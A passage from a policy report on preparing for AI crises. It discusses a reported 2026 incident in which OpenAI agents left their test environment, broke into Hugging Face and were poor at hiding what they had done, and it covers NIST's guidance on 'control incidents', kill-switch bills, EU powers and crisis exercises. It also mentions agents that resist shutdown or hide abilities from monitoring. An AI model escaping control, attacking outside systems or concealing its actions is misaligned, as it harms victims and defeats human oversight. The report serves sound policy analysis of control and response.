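Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, published on 14 September 2026, offers a middle ground between these two camps. They agree with the security practitioners that the attack is mainly a story about security and that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately. They say it would have been prevented by known methods of control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if its goals are wrong. They think safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because those researchers assume an endless list of harms will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify specific risks and defend against each. They see cyberattack as the urgent one, since agents can carry it out by themselves, and want similar investment against biological and military risks.

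But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods to a new domain. They say controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will stay manageable only if companies and governments invest enough as the agents improve. They want research into better methods, work to turn known techniques into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt them. They agree with the safety researchers that technical and policy measures are urgently needed, but think an extra dollar would probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

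Kapoor and Narayanan also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this clear. Others have gone further and proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Holding back open-source AI would conflict with Kapoor and Narayanan's support for open model releases, although their call for liability does not commit them to strict liability. Courts may rule on liability before policymakers act. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that by late November AI companies were already facing lawsuits over loss of control.

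In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping AI under human control would not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. In the essay, they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before its release. They also say they underplayed jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cyberattacks.

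The first two errors are connected. The 2025 argument relied on customers refusing to buy badly controlled AI. But nobody buys a model still being tested, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a customer. Toner found the same gap in public policy. The safety checks the White House had begun to expect of developers came just before a model's release, but companies were already using their most advanced systems internally.

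Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their view have held up, above all the continuity hypothesis, their expectation that AI's dangers will become apparent gradually. They point out that the public learned of "rogue" agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The hypothesis is important for crisis planning because it implies that there will be small incidents to learn from before large ones arrive.

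One weakness of the hypothesis is that the record includes only incidents somebody noticed, so it would miss agents that hid well. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that a large amount of hidden activity would probably have done some visible damage by now. That reply is reasonable for 2026, but it will become less so if agents get better at hiding, as Christiano expects.

### Adapting a plan that depends on unfinished research

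After September, the third premise, that plans need adapting rather than replacing, requires a condition. Hugging Face could handle the break-in with the methods it would have used against human intruders, so the premise still holds for a victim. OpenAI, however, had to recognise that its own agents were the intruders, stop them, and be sure it had stopped them all. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have been enough in July, but that some of the methods needed for more capable agents still have to be developed.

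Adapting a plan normally means changing deadlines, phone numbers and the order of steps. A team can do that in a few weeks of meetings and test the changes in a rehearsal, but it can't rehearse using a tool that nobody has built. Kapoor and Narayanan call themselves "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investment and policy. The premise is therefore a forecast about spending and research as well as a description of plans.

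Their view of cyberattacks has changed too. In May 2026 they doubted that extraordinary government action was justified. By September they thought it plausible that agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and although they were not certain, they judged the evidence strong enough for urgent action. They still recommend fairly ordinary measures: liability, standards for how companies run themselves, and help for defenders.

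The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote before the attack, disputes the whole approach, denying that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. The July attack does not settle the disagreement. OpenAI's agents were badly aligned for the task and poorly controlled, and either better alignment or better control might have prevented the attack. The disagreement is about much more capable agents, which would look for weaknesses in any control that people devised.

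### The Morris worm

Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the Hugging Face attack the most consequential hack since the Morris worm of 1988. The comparison makes the case for applying past lessons look strong, because the worm, which was an accident, led to the creation of CERT. The Foundation for American Innovation draws the same parallel and gives enough history to check it.

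The Morris worm resembles the 2026 attacks in many ways. Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old student at Cornell, released it on the evening of 2 November to measure the size of the network, but a mistake in the code made it spread far faster than he intended. He considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, then realised that he had lost control. OpenAI's agents were also part of an experiment meant to measure something. In both cases the first defenders did not know what they were facing. The worm was designed to cover its tracks and could pass for ordinary activity. A Cornell commission found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, but also that he had worked in a culture without clear security norms or reporting policies. Saxe makes much the same complaint about the laboratories.

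The differences matter more for anyone planning a response. The worm ran on its victims' own machines, so anyone with an infected computer could disconnect it and take the program apart. Three hours after the worm appeared, people at Berkeley and MIT were warning others to disconnect. By morning, teams there had worked out much of what it did, and what they learned from one copy helped with the others. In 2026 the victim had no copy of the attacker to study. OpenAI held the models and most of the records, and outsiders saw what the company gave them.

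In 1988, thousands of victims also had the same problem on the same night, which gave them a reason to cooperate and later to pay for a permanent team. In July 2026, Hugging Face was the main victim, and the agents reached few other outside systems. Hugging Face's interests also differed from OpenAI's. Lack of trust slowed the emergency teams that followed the worm, and trust is likely to be even harder to build when one organisation has just attacked another.

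Another difference is that few people in 1988 had imagined such an accident, whereas Toner calls it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected something like the Hugging Face attack and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent it. Morris did not release another worm, but AI companies kept testing and training agents. Some incidents that came to light later had happened before July, including an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

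Creating a response team, the lesson people usually draw from the 1988 worm, is only part of the most useful one. Nobody was in charge in 1988, so a team was a large step forward. In 2026 America already had a cybersecurity agency, a network of emergency teams and an FBI that took Hugging Face's report, but they had no quick way to learn which AI company's agents were responsible. A new team would not have known either on 16 July unless developers had been obliged, or at least in the habit, of telling it about agents that had gone missing.

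### NIST's guidance on rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents while a company is training or testing AI. "Super Intelligence" in the document's title just means artificial intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order had told federal agencies to use that term instead.

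The need for something like this was apparent before the attack. Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST in filings that its definition of an incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). In May, NIST raised this report's question in slides for a workshop, asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. More than 400 people took part in the workshop.

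The agencies created a new category, the control incident, but kept an existing procedure. In a control incident, agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits their operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The harm need not involve hacking, and can come from an agent moving money without permission or operating a machine in an unauthorised way. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. In the hypothetical case of the forty hospitals, criminals told the agents what to do, so that attack would not be a control incident and would fall under the usual cyber plans.

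The procedure builds on NIST's existing incident guidance, and its five stages are to prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of what the agencies ask of responders would be familiar to a computer-security team, with some additions:

- Stop the agent automatically, and in a serious case suspend the training or testing of similar agents as well.
- Keep the model, its environment and records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can work out what happened.
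- Cancel any passwords and access keys the agent may have used, rebuild the affected systems from verified copies, and look for anything it left behind to get back in.
- Find the underlying cause, not just the flaw that the agent exploited.
- Before restarting, check that the monitoring, the records and the means of shutting agents down are all working.

Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the agencies want operators to treat everything an agent produces as a possible trap. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also want senior managers to be satisfied with the level of risk before any test starts or resumes.

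These steps closely fit the summer's mistakes. An operator that followed them would have treated the earlier escapes inside OpenAI as control incidents, even though no outsider was harmed, and would have had to find their cause and test its safeguards before continuing. But the agencies wrote the list after the attack, so the close fit is unsurprising, and nobody has yet had to follow the list in an emergency.

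The Russian technology site iXBT judges that the document gathers existing practices into one checklist and contains no fundamentally new methods of protection. That supports the claim that plans only need adapting. NIST's own staff are less sure, and warn in a separate report on the May workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists some of the reasons. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what went wrong because an AI system can respond differently to the same input.

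NIST, which wrote the standard playbook for handling computer-security incidents, is treating its adaptation to AI as substantial work. It now plans to revise its main incident guide and is considering splitting it into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and one for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The first would continue existing practice. The second would cover harm done by a system that nobody had hacked, which computer-security teams have not been responsible for.

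### The organisation on the receiving end

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed because the agencies wrote it for the organisations that run the agents, not for those the agents attack. He adds that victims hear too late. Ariel Parnes works for Mitiga, a security company, so he has an interest in potential victims worrying about this.

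He is right about the audience. The agencies address companies that train and test advanced agents, and say that companies deploying agents can use the practices too. In July, Hugging Face was neither kind of company. The new category is also hard to apply from outside, because it depends on whether somebody instructed the agent, and only the operator may know that. The operator also does the monitoring. A victim sees an intruder in its systems but cannot tell whether a criminal sent it or a laboratory lost track of it.

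The criticism needs some qualification, because the agencies do ask operators to notify all affected parties, according to iXBT. National Law Review says they also recommend channels through which outsiders can report problems to an operator. Through such a channel, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI on 16 July whether the intruders were its agents, but only if it had guessed that OpenAI was the company to ask. The practices are also voluntary, so a company can keep quiet unless a law requires it to speak.

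Victims have the ordinary cyber guidance, which works whoever is behind an intrusion. An annex for AI agents would also have to tell them how to recognise an AI intruder and whom to call if its operator is unknown. Technicians can write the guidance on recognition. Before the annex could name a contact, some organisation would have to agree to take calls at any hour, and the AI companies would have to agree to answer its calls.

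## Powers agreed before a crisis

Suppose security staff at one of the forty hospitals identified the company whose model the attackers' agents were running on, and reached someone there. The company might still refuse to cut the agents off, because it doubted the evidence or worried about the thousands of legitimate customers using the same model. Someone would then need the legal authority to order it to act. A government can decide who has that authority beforehand or during the attack. People with very different views of AI would rather decide beforehand, but they agree much less about what the authority should cover.

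### What lawmakers have to settle

A pre-authorised power is a legal power to act in a crisis, within limits lawmakers set in advance. A complete one has a trigger (the event that allows its use), a holder (the official or body that may use it), a permitted act, a time limit and a review. For the hospital attack, a legislature might let a cybersecurity agency order an AI company to suspend particular accounts once technicians had confirmed that they were attacking hospitals. The order might lapse after three days unless a judge renewed it, and public auditors might later check whether the agency had used the power properly. An automatic trading halt is an extreme version, because its rule is precise enough for a machine to apply.

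Emergency declarations are looser, although the laws behind them also predate the crisis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that many American states wrote their emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. These laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A governor could use such a law in an AI shock, but legislators have mostly not decided which of these powers would suit one, or when the governor would have to give them up.

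A precautionary restriction applies before anything has gone wrong. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. According to a summary from Sanders's office, it would ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Whatever its merits, a ban like this would not tell officials what to do during a crisis at a company that had broken it, or at one whose models fell just below its threshold.

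### Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Two American bank failures show the difference that a power agreed in advance can make. In September 2008 Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion of debt, was running out of firms willing to lend to it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures Americans' bank deposits, had long had the power to take over a failing bank, run it temporarily and sell it. But that power applied only to banks with insured deposits, so it did not cover Lehman's parent company or trading businesses. Officials spent the weekend of 13 and 14 September looking for a private buyer. The most likely buyer, Barclays, could not go ahead because British regulators would not waive a shareholder vote, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

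A bankruptcy court freezes creditors' claims and sorts them out slowly, which suits a failed retailer better than a firm with hundreds of thousands of open trades. On Tuesday a money-market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors rushed to leave similar funds. The same day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion to prevent another collapse.

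The Federal Reserve's leaders later said that they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball disputed this in a 2018 book, concluding that Lehman had enough and that the Federal Reserve chose not to lend. Even if he is right, a loan would have kept Lehman going, and no American authority had the power to close a firm of that kind in an orderly way. Congress created that power in 2010.

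The FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, the morning after the run. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to companies that needed the money to pay wages. The FDIC normally has to close a bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which could have left those companies waiting for some of their money and perhaps losing it. But a 1991 law lets the FDIC use a more expensive method if two thirds of its own board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it, and if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, finds that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. They had all agreed by Sunday evening. On Monday customers could withdraw all their money from a temporary bank run by the FDIC, which found a buyer two weeks later.

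The exception has most of the features of a pre-authorised power. It is clear what triggers it and who can use it, it permits one act, and Congress's auditors must review each use. It has no expiry date, but since 2010 officials have been able to use it only for a bank that the FDIC is already closing. It also fits the premise that crisis tools work whatever the cause, since Congress wrote it long before customers could withdraw their deposits on their phones. Officials had to judge how much harm the failure would do, but did not have to agree on why the bank had failed.

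Two cases are too few to establish how much of the difference came from the power, especially since Lehman collapsed during a worldwide crisis and Silicon Valley Bank did not. First Republic, another large bank, still collapsed seven weeks after the rescue. Critics argue that protecting every depositor encourages companies to be careless about where they keep their money. Other banks also had to cover the cost, which was about $16 billion including the rescue of a second bank's depositors. Still, because the power already existed in 2023, officials could spend the weekend deciding whether to use it instead of looking for a way to act without it, as officials had to in 2008.

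### Export controls on an AI model

In June 2026 American officials wanted to restrict an AI model quickly but had no law designed for that. They were worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and use it to find weaknesses in software. The Commerce Department used export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of such controls against a particular advanced model on national security grounds.

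Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export. The directive therefore barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody late on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off American customers, because the tool available to officials sorted people by nationality, which had little to do with the suspected problem.

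The directive had a clear holder but few of the other parts. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The restrictions ended through negotiation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, then relaxed the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to new models, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for such weaknesses and a shared playbook for responding.

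Even opponents of the directive accepted that governments should have some authority here. AI Village, a community of AI security specialists, helped draft an open letter asking the government to reconsider, but acknowledged in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate. Anthropic said it supported a legal power to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Having just lost its main product for two weeks, Anthropic had obvious reasons to prefer predictable rules, and supporting such a power in principle commits it to little until someone drafts one.

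Because they lacked a suitable power, officials stood by in 2008 while a court took over Lehman, but in 2026 they stretched a law written for something else to deal with Fable 5.

### The American bills of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face prompted several bills in Congress. None had become law by late November.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main provision | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
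| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Large developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can order them to | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | NIST writes standards for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September |
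| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | John Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must build in a switch, which they control themselves | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act, House | Tom Kean Jr (Republican) | Keeps humans in control of complex AI systems, in Kean's description | Introduced on 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Audits of developers, and a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend development | Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November |

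The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains the most detailed emergency power. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no access to a company's servers. The company would have to carry out the department's orders itself, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying them.

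The Secretary could act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases where a system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, or hides its abilities or actions from monitoring. Lieu and Moran count loss of control as well, which they define as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

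The damage threshold is about as objective as a trigger can be, though officials would seldom know the total damage on the first day. The definition of loss of control is much looser. Read literally, it could cover an AI customer-service agent that closed complaints without solving them because it was scored on how many it closed. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so nobody would expect a shutdown over that, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

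The Secretary would act through the director of CISA after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would not need their agreement, so one department could act alone, which the bank exception does not allow. The permitted steps range from suspending a single account to shutting a model down completely. A company ordered to act would have to preserve the model and its records for investigators and tell users where possible.

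The bill is weakest on time limits and review. An order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary has to report to Congress on each order, but with no deadline, and Congress does not have to approve the order.

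It is unclear whether the power would have covered the attack that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during testing. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "structured testing", which it also excludes, so a company could argue in court that the exclusion applied. In any case, OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible, and no official could have sent it an order before then.

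The criminals operating the agents would intend the attack on forty hospitals, but the AI company would not. Whether the attack counted would probably depend on the deaths or costs it caused, which nobody could add up on the first morning.

The other bills would do less in a crisis or would apply before one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the guidance under the Stop Rogue AI Act would cover how to track agents and verify who built them. That would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whom to call, but it gives nobody the power to issue an order. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to use the switch with the company, so it would not help if the company refused. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials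 could therefore act before any harm occurred, based on a prediction that the company would almost certainly dispute.

Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul's objection blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought such an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The thresholds in Lieu and Moran's bill partly answer Paul's complaint about which systems are covered, although Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year.

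Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, some of these powers are already law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. It can demand documents and test a model. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

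The Commission can act without waiting for an incident, starting from a warning by its panel of independent scientists or from its own tests. Its power is therefore broader than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act and closer to a precautionary restriction. However, the Commission must give reasons tied to a particular model, and the EU's legislators passed the AI Act in the ordinary way.

The European power comes from product safety law, under which authorities take faulty toys or machines off the market, and it could be slow in a crisis. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission can act without waiting in urgent cases, but the AI Act has no separate emergency procedure for short orders that expire automatically. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the Commission, like Homeland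 Security under the American bill, might struggle to reach a model that had escaped from a laboratory test.

### What an order would miss and what it would stop

A shutdown order does not work on an open-weight model after its release, because the developer can no longer switch it off. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says that his bill as written does not cover such models, because users can change whatever they like after the release. The gang attacking the hospitals could therefore avoid the law by using a downloaded model, perhaps a weaker one. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

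Stolen copies would be out of reach for the same reason, as would a system that had copied itself to computers its developer did not control. An order also cannot undo what the agents have already done, so hospital staff would still have to do their usual recovery work. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, says that AI now runs on phones, laptops and office networks as well as in data centres, and somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

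Even a company that wanted to obey might find it hard. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers in June to check whether other suppliers were still sending requests to the suspended models on their behalf. The data-security company Kiteworks, which has a commercial interest in the subject, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

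An order could cause considerable disruption. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could still use its older models. A shutdown of a company's whole range would leave them with fewer alternatives. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that small companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same model.

Lieu and Moran's bill requires Homeland Security to weigh the danger of disrupting essential infrastructure when it writes its rules, and lets it ask for a plan to move services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But only the AI company can appeal against an order. A hospital that needed the model to sort urgent referrals could not appeal, even if a longer shutdown put its patients in more danger than the original fault did.

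The bank comparison is least helpful here. The FDIC could protect customers because it took control of Silicon Valley Bank and kept it running. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could order a model to stop but would have no way to run a safe version for the hospitals that relied on it. For a closer equivalent, officials, hospitals and suppliers would have to agree beforehand that a second supplier would serve essential users.

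### How far the agreement goes

Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of emergency powers. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists three features that each make a government intervention more "extraordinary": it restricts activity because of expected rather than actual harm, it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking through unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order. They don't rule out such interventions, but want a stronger justification with each additional feature.

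The history of export controls explains the caution about using them. The American government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that the limits on government powers will keep moving, and they ask supporters of extraordinary intervention to say now where they would stop. A month after they published their essay, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5.

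By Kapoor and Narayanan's own test, however, a narrow pre-authorised power is not very extraordinary. If Congress passed a law allowing an order against a model that had already caused serious harm on its own, the order would respond to real harm and fall on the company responsible, and Congress would have debated its limits. The order would look more extraordinary if criminals had misused the model, because it would then burden a company and its customers for somebody else's crime. Kapoor and Narayanan would still rather spend political effort on resilience, and they think unilateral action appeals to people partly because normal American policymaking is slow. But they allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, which fits a temporary order better than a permanent ban.

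The Cato Institute accepts that a governor may occasionally need emergency powers in an AI crisis, and wants legislators to limit those powers before one arises. It cites the reforms that followed COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. Cato thinks these changes became needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

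For AI, the Cato Institute proposes an objective trigger, perhaps a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property. Cato answers worries about speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours. This is a good defense of the time limit, because a deadline 14 days away does not delay the first order. It is less convincing on the trigger, because independent findings can come late. For example, METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face attack more than a month after it happened.

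Others put speed first. The Progressive, an American political magazine, published a column by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers. The student wants the government to have advance authority to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins, and complains that California requires companies to report AI catastrophes but cannot act on the reports. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents a similar power as a way to control systems that can cause catastrophic harm. People who fear an AI takeover have a further reason to want an early trigger, because once a system has escaped its developer, there may be nobody who can carry out a shutdown order.

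Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any such law would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to use it quickly against cyber intrusions and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, given how long it took to identify the agents' owner in July. But the Fable 5 directive suggests that without a law the government may still intervene, with a cruder tool. The AI Kill Switch Act does not stop the Commerce Department from using that tool, export controls, on a model again.

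Most of these writers and officials could probably accept a power that had a named holder, applied to one model or a few accounts after a confirmed incident, expired unless renewed, and allowed a quick court appeal. To meet those conditions, the AI Kill Switch Act would need an expiry date and a tighter definition of loss of control. Thierer and Paul might still object to requiring companies to build the switch, and Kennedy would leave its use to the companies.

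The deepest disagreement is over whether officials should be able to act on warning signs. The Cato Institute would require independent scrutiny of a laboratory's internal alarm before officials acted on it, while those who fear loss of control think the alarm may be the only warning. The bank exception suggests a compromise. Officials use their judgement to invoke it, but several bodies have to agree, which took one weekend in 2023. An AI law could similarly let officials restrict a model for a few days if two or three agencies agreed that the signs were serious, and require independent technical findings for anything longer. However, the FDIC had closed hundreds of banks before Silicon Valley Bank failed and its staff knew the procedure well, whereas agencies with a new power over AI models would be using it for the first time.

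## Exercises

The FDIC's staff learned to close banks by closing hundreds of them. Nobody wants officials to learn to handle AI shocks that way, so they will have to practise. An exercise is a rehearsal of a crisis response, from a discussion round a table to a live drill. Exercises cost little, and people on both sides of the argument about whether past lessons apply to AI shocks recommend them. Past exercises have often revealed weaknesses, but governments have been much worse at fixing them.

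### What each kind can reveal

The four main kinds are good at finding different faults. The table applies them to the invented attack on forty hospitals.

| Kind | How it would work for the hospitals | Faults it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, or "tabletop" | Managers sit together and say what they would do as an organiser reveals more of the attack | Two managers each believe the other decides whether to cut the network |
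| Simulation | Staff at their own desks ring and email one another as they would on the night, while organisers invent the incoming reports | Old phone numbers; one official with more calls than anybody could answer |
| Live drill | A hospital switches off one ward's systems and works on paper | Missing forms; backups that will not restore |
| Stress test | Analysts calculate how long each hospital could treat patients without its systems | Too few staff or too little stock to last the week |

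Like a rehearsal, a stress test uses an imagined crisis to find out what would fail in an organisation, though nobody practises a response.

Discussions take few resources and are good for finding missing contacts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI company whose staff fear that a new system will soon escape control. Some of them could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. An hour's discussion between a real company and a real agency would reveal that problem.

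False assumptions are harder to find because everyone in the room may share them. Suppose the hospital, its network contractor and the national agency all assume that the contractor's AI monitoring tool will be running. Their discussion could go smoothly, and they would probably discover the mistake only in a live drill where the organisers turned the tool off.

### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people from ministries, the NHS, local emergency forums and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They worked through the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that would make up to half the population ill and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Public Health England, which ran the exercise for the Department of Health, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

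Some findings were specific enough to act on. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by discharging patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care homes and home carers could take them. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many without a coronavirus test.

The organisers drew up 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed eight of them. Officials had put much of the work aside to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government did not publish the exercise report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy, so for three years few people outside government could ask whether officials had acted on the lessons.

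Cygnus did lead to some useful preparation. After the exercise, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and the draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The lesson carried over to a different disease because officials had already turned it into a draft law they could adapt.

### The bank stress tests of 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks might fail, so they distrusted nearly all of them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated that the 19 largest would lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened, and in May they published the results bank by bank. Ten banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total, including almost $34 billion for Bank of America.

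Each of the ten banks had a month to submit a plan and six months to raise the money. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not find it elsewhere, on terms that most banks wanted to avoid. Nine met the target by the deadline, and the Treasury covered the remaining gap at GMAC, a car-loan company.

The regulators' harsher scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, which was too low; the actual figure was 9.3%. The extra capital was still useful because it absorbs losses from any cause.

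After Cygnus, by contrast, nobody outside government knew which lessons were outstanding, no deadline applied and no department was penalised for delay. The comparison slightly overstates what the stress tests achieved, because other government support was also propping up the banks in 2009 and the economy began to recover that summer. It is also easier to see when a bank has filled a capital shortfall, which is a sum of money, than to say when a hospital has settled who may disconnect its network. A regulator could still set a date for the hospital to name that person, and test the answer in another exercise.

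Publication and deadlines do not help if the test is too easy. In July 2011 European regulators passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia with a comfortable margin, and in October the Belgian government had to buy its Belgian banking business to prevent a collapse. The test had allowed too little for losses on the debt of troubled governments, which investors feared at the time.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

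The evidence that exercises improve real responses is thin. Skryabina and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed published studies of exercises in health services. Participants generally said they had learned something and felt more confident, and organisers generally found gaps in their plans. Few researchers had checked whether the organisations closed those gaps or did better in a real emergency. Hsu and colleagues (2004) had earlier reviewed training for hospital staff in mass-casualty incidents and also found too little evidence for firm conclusions.

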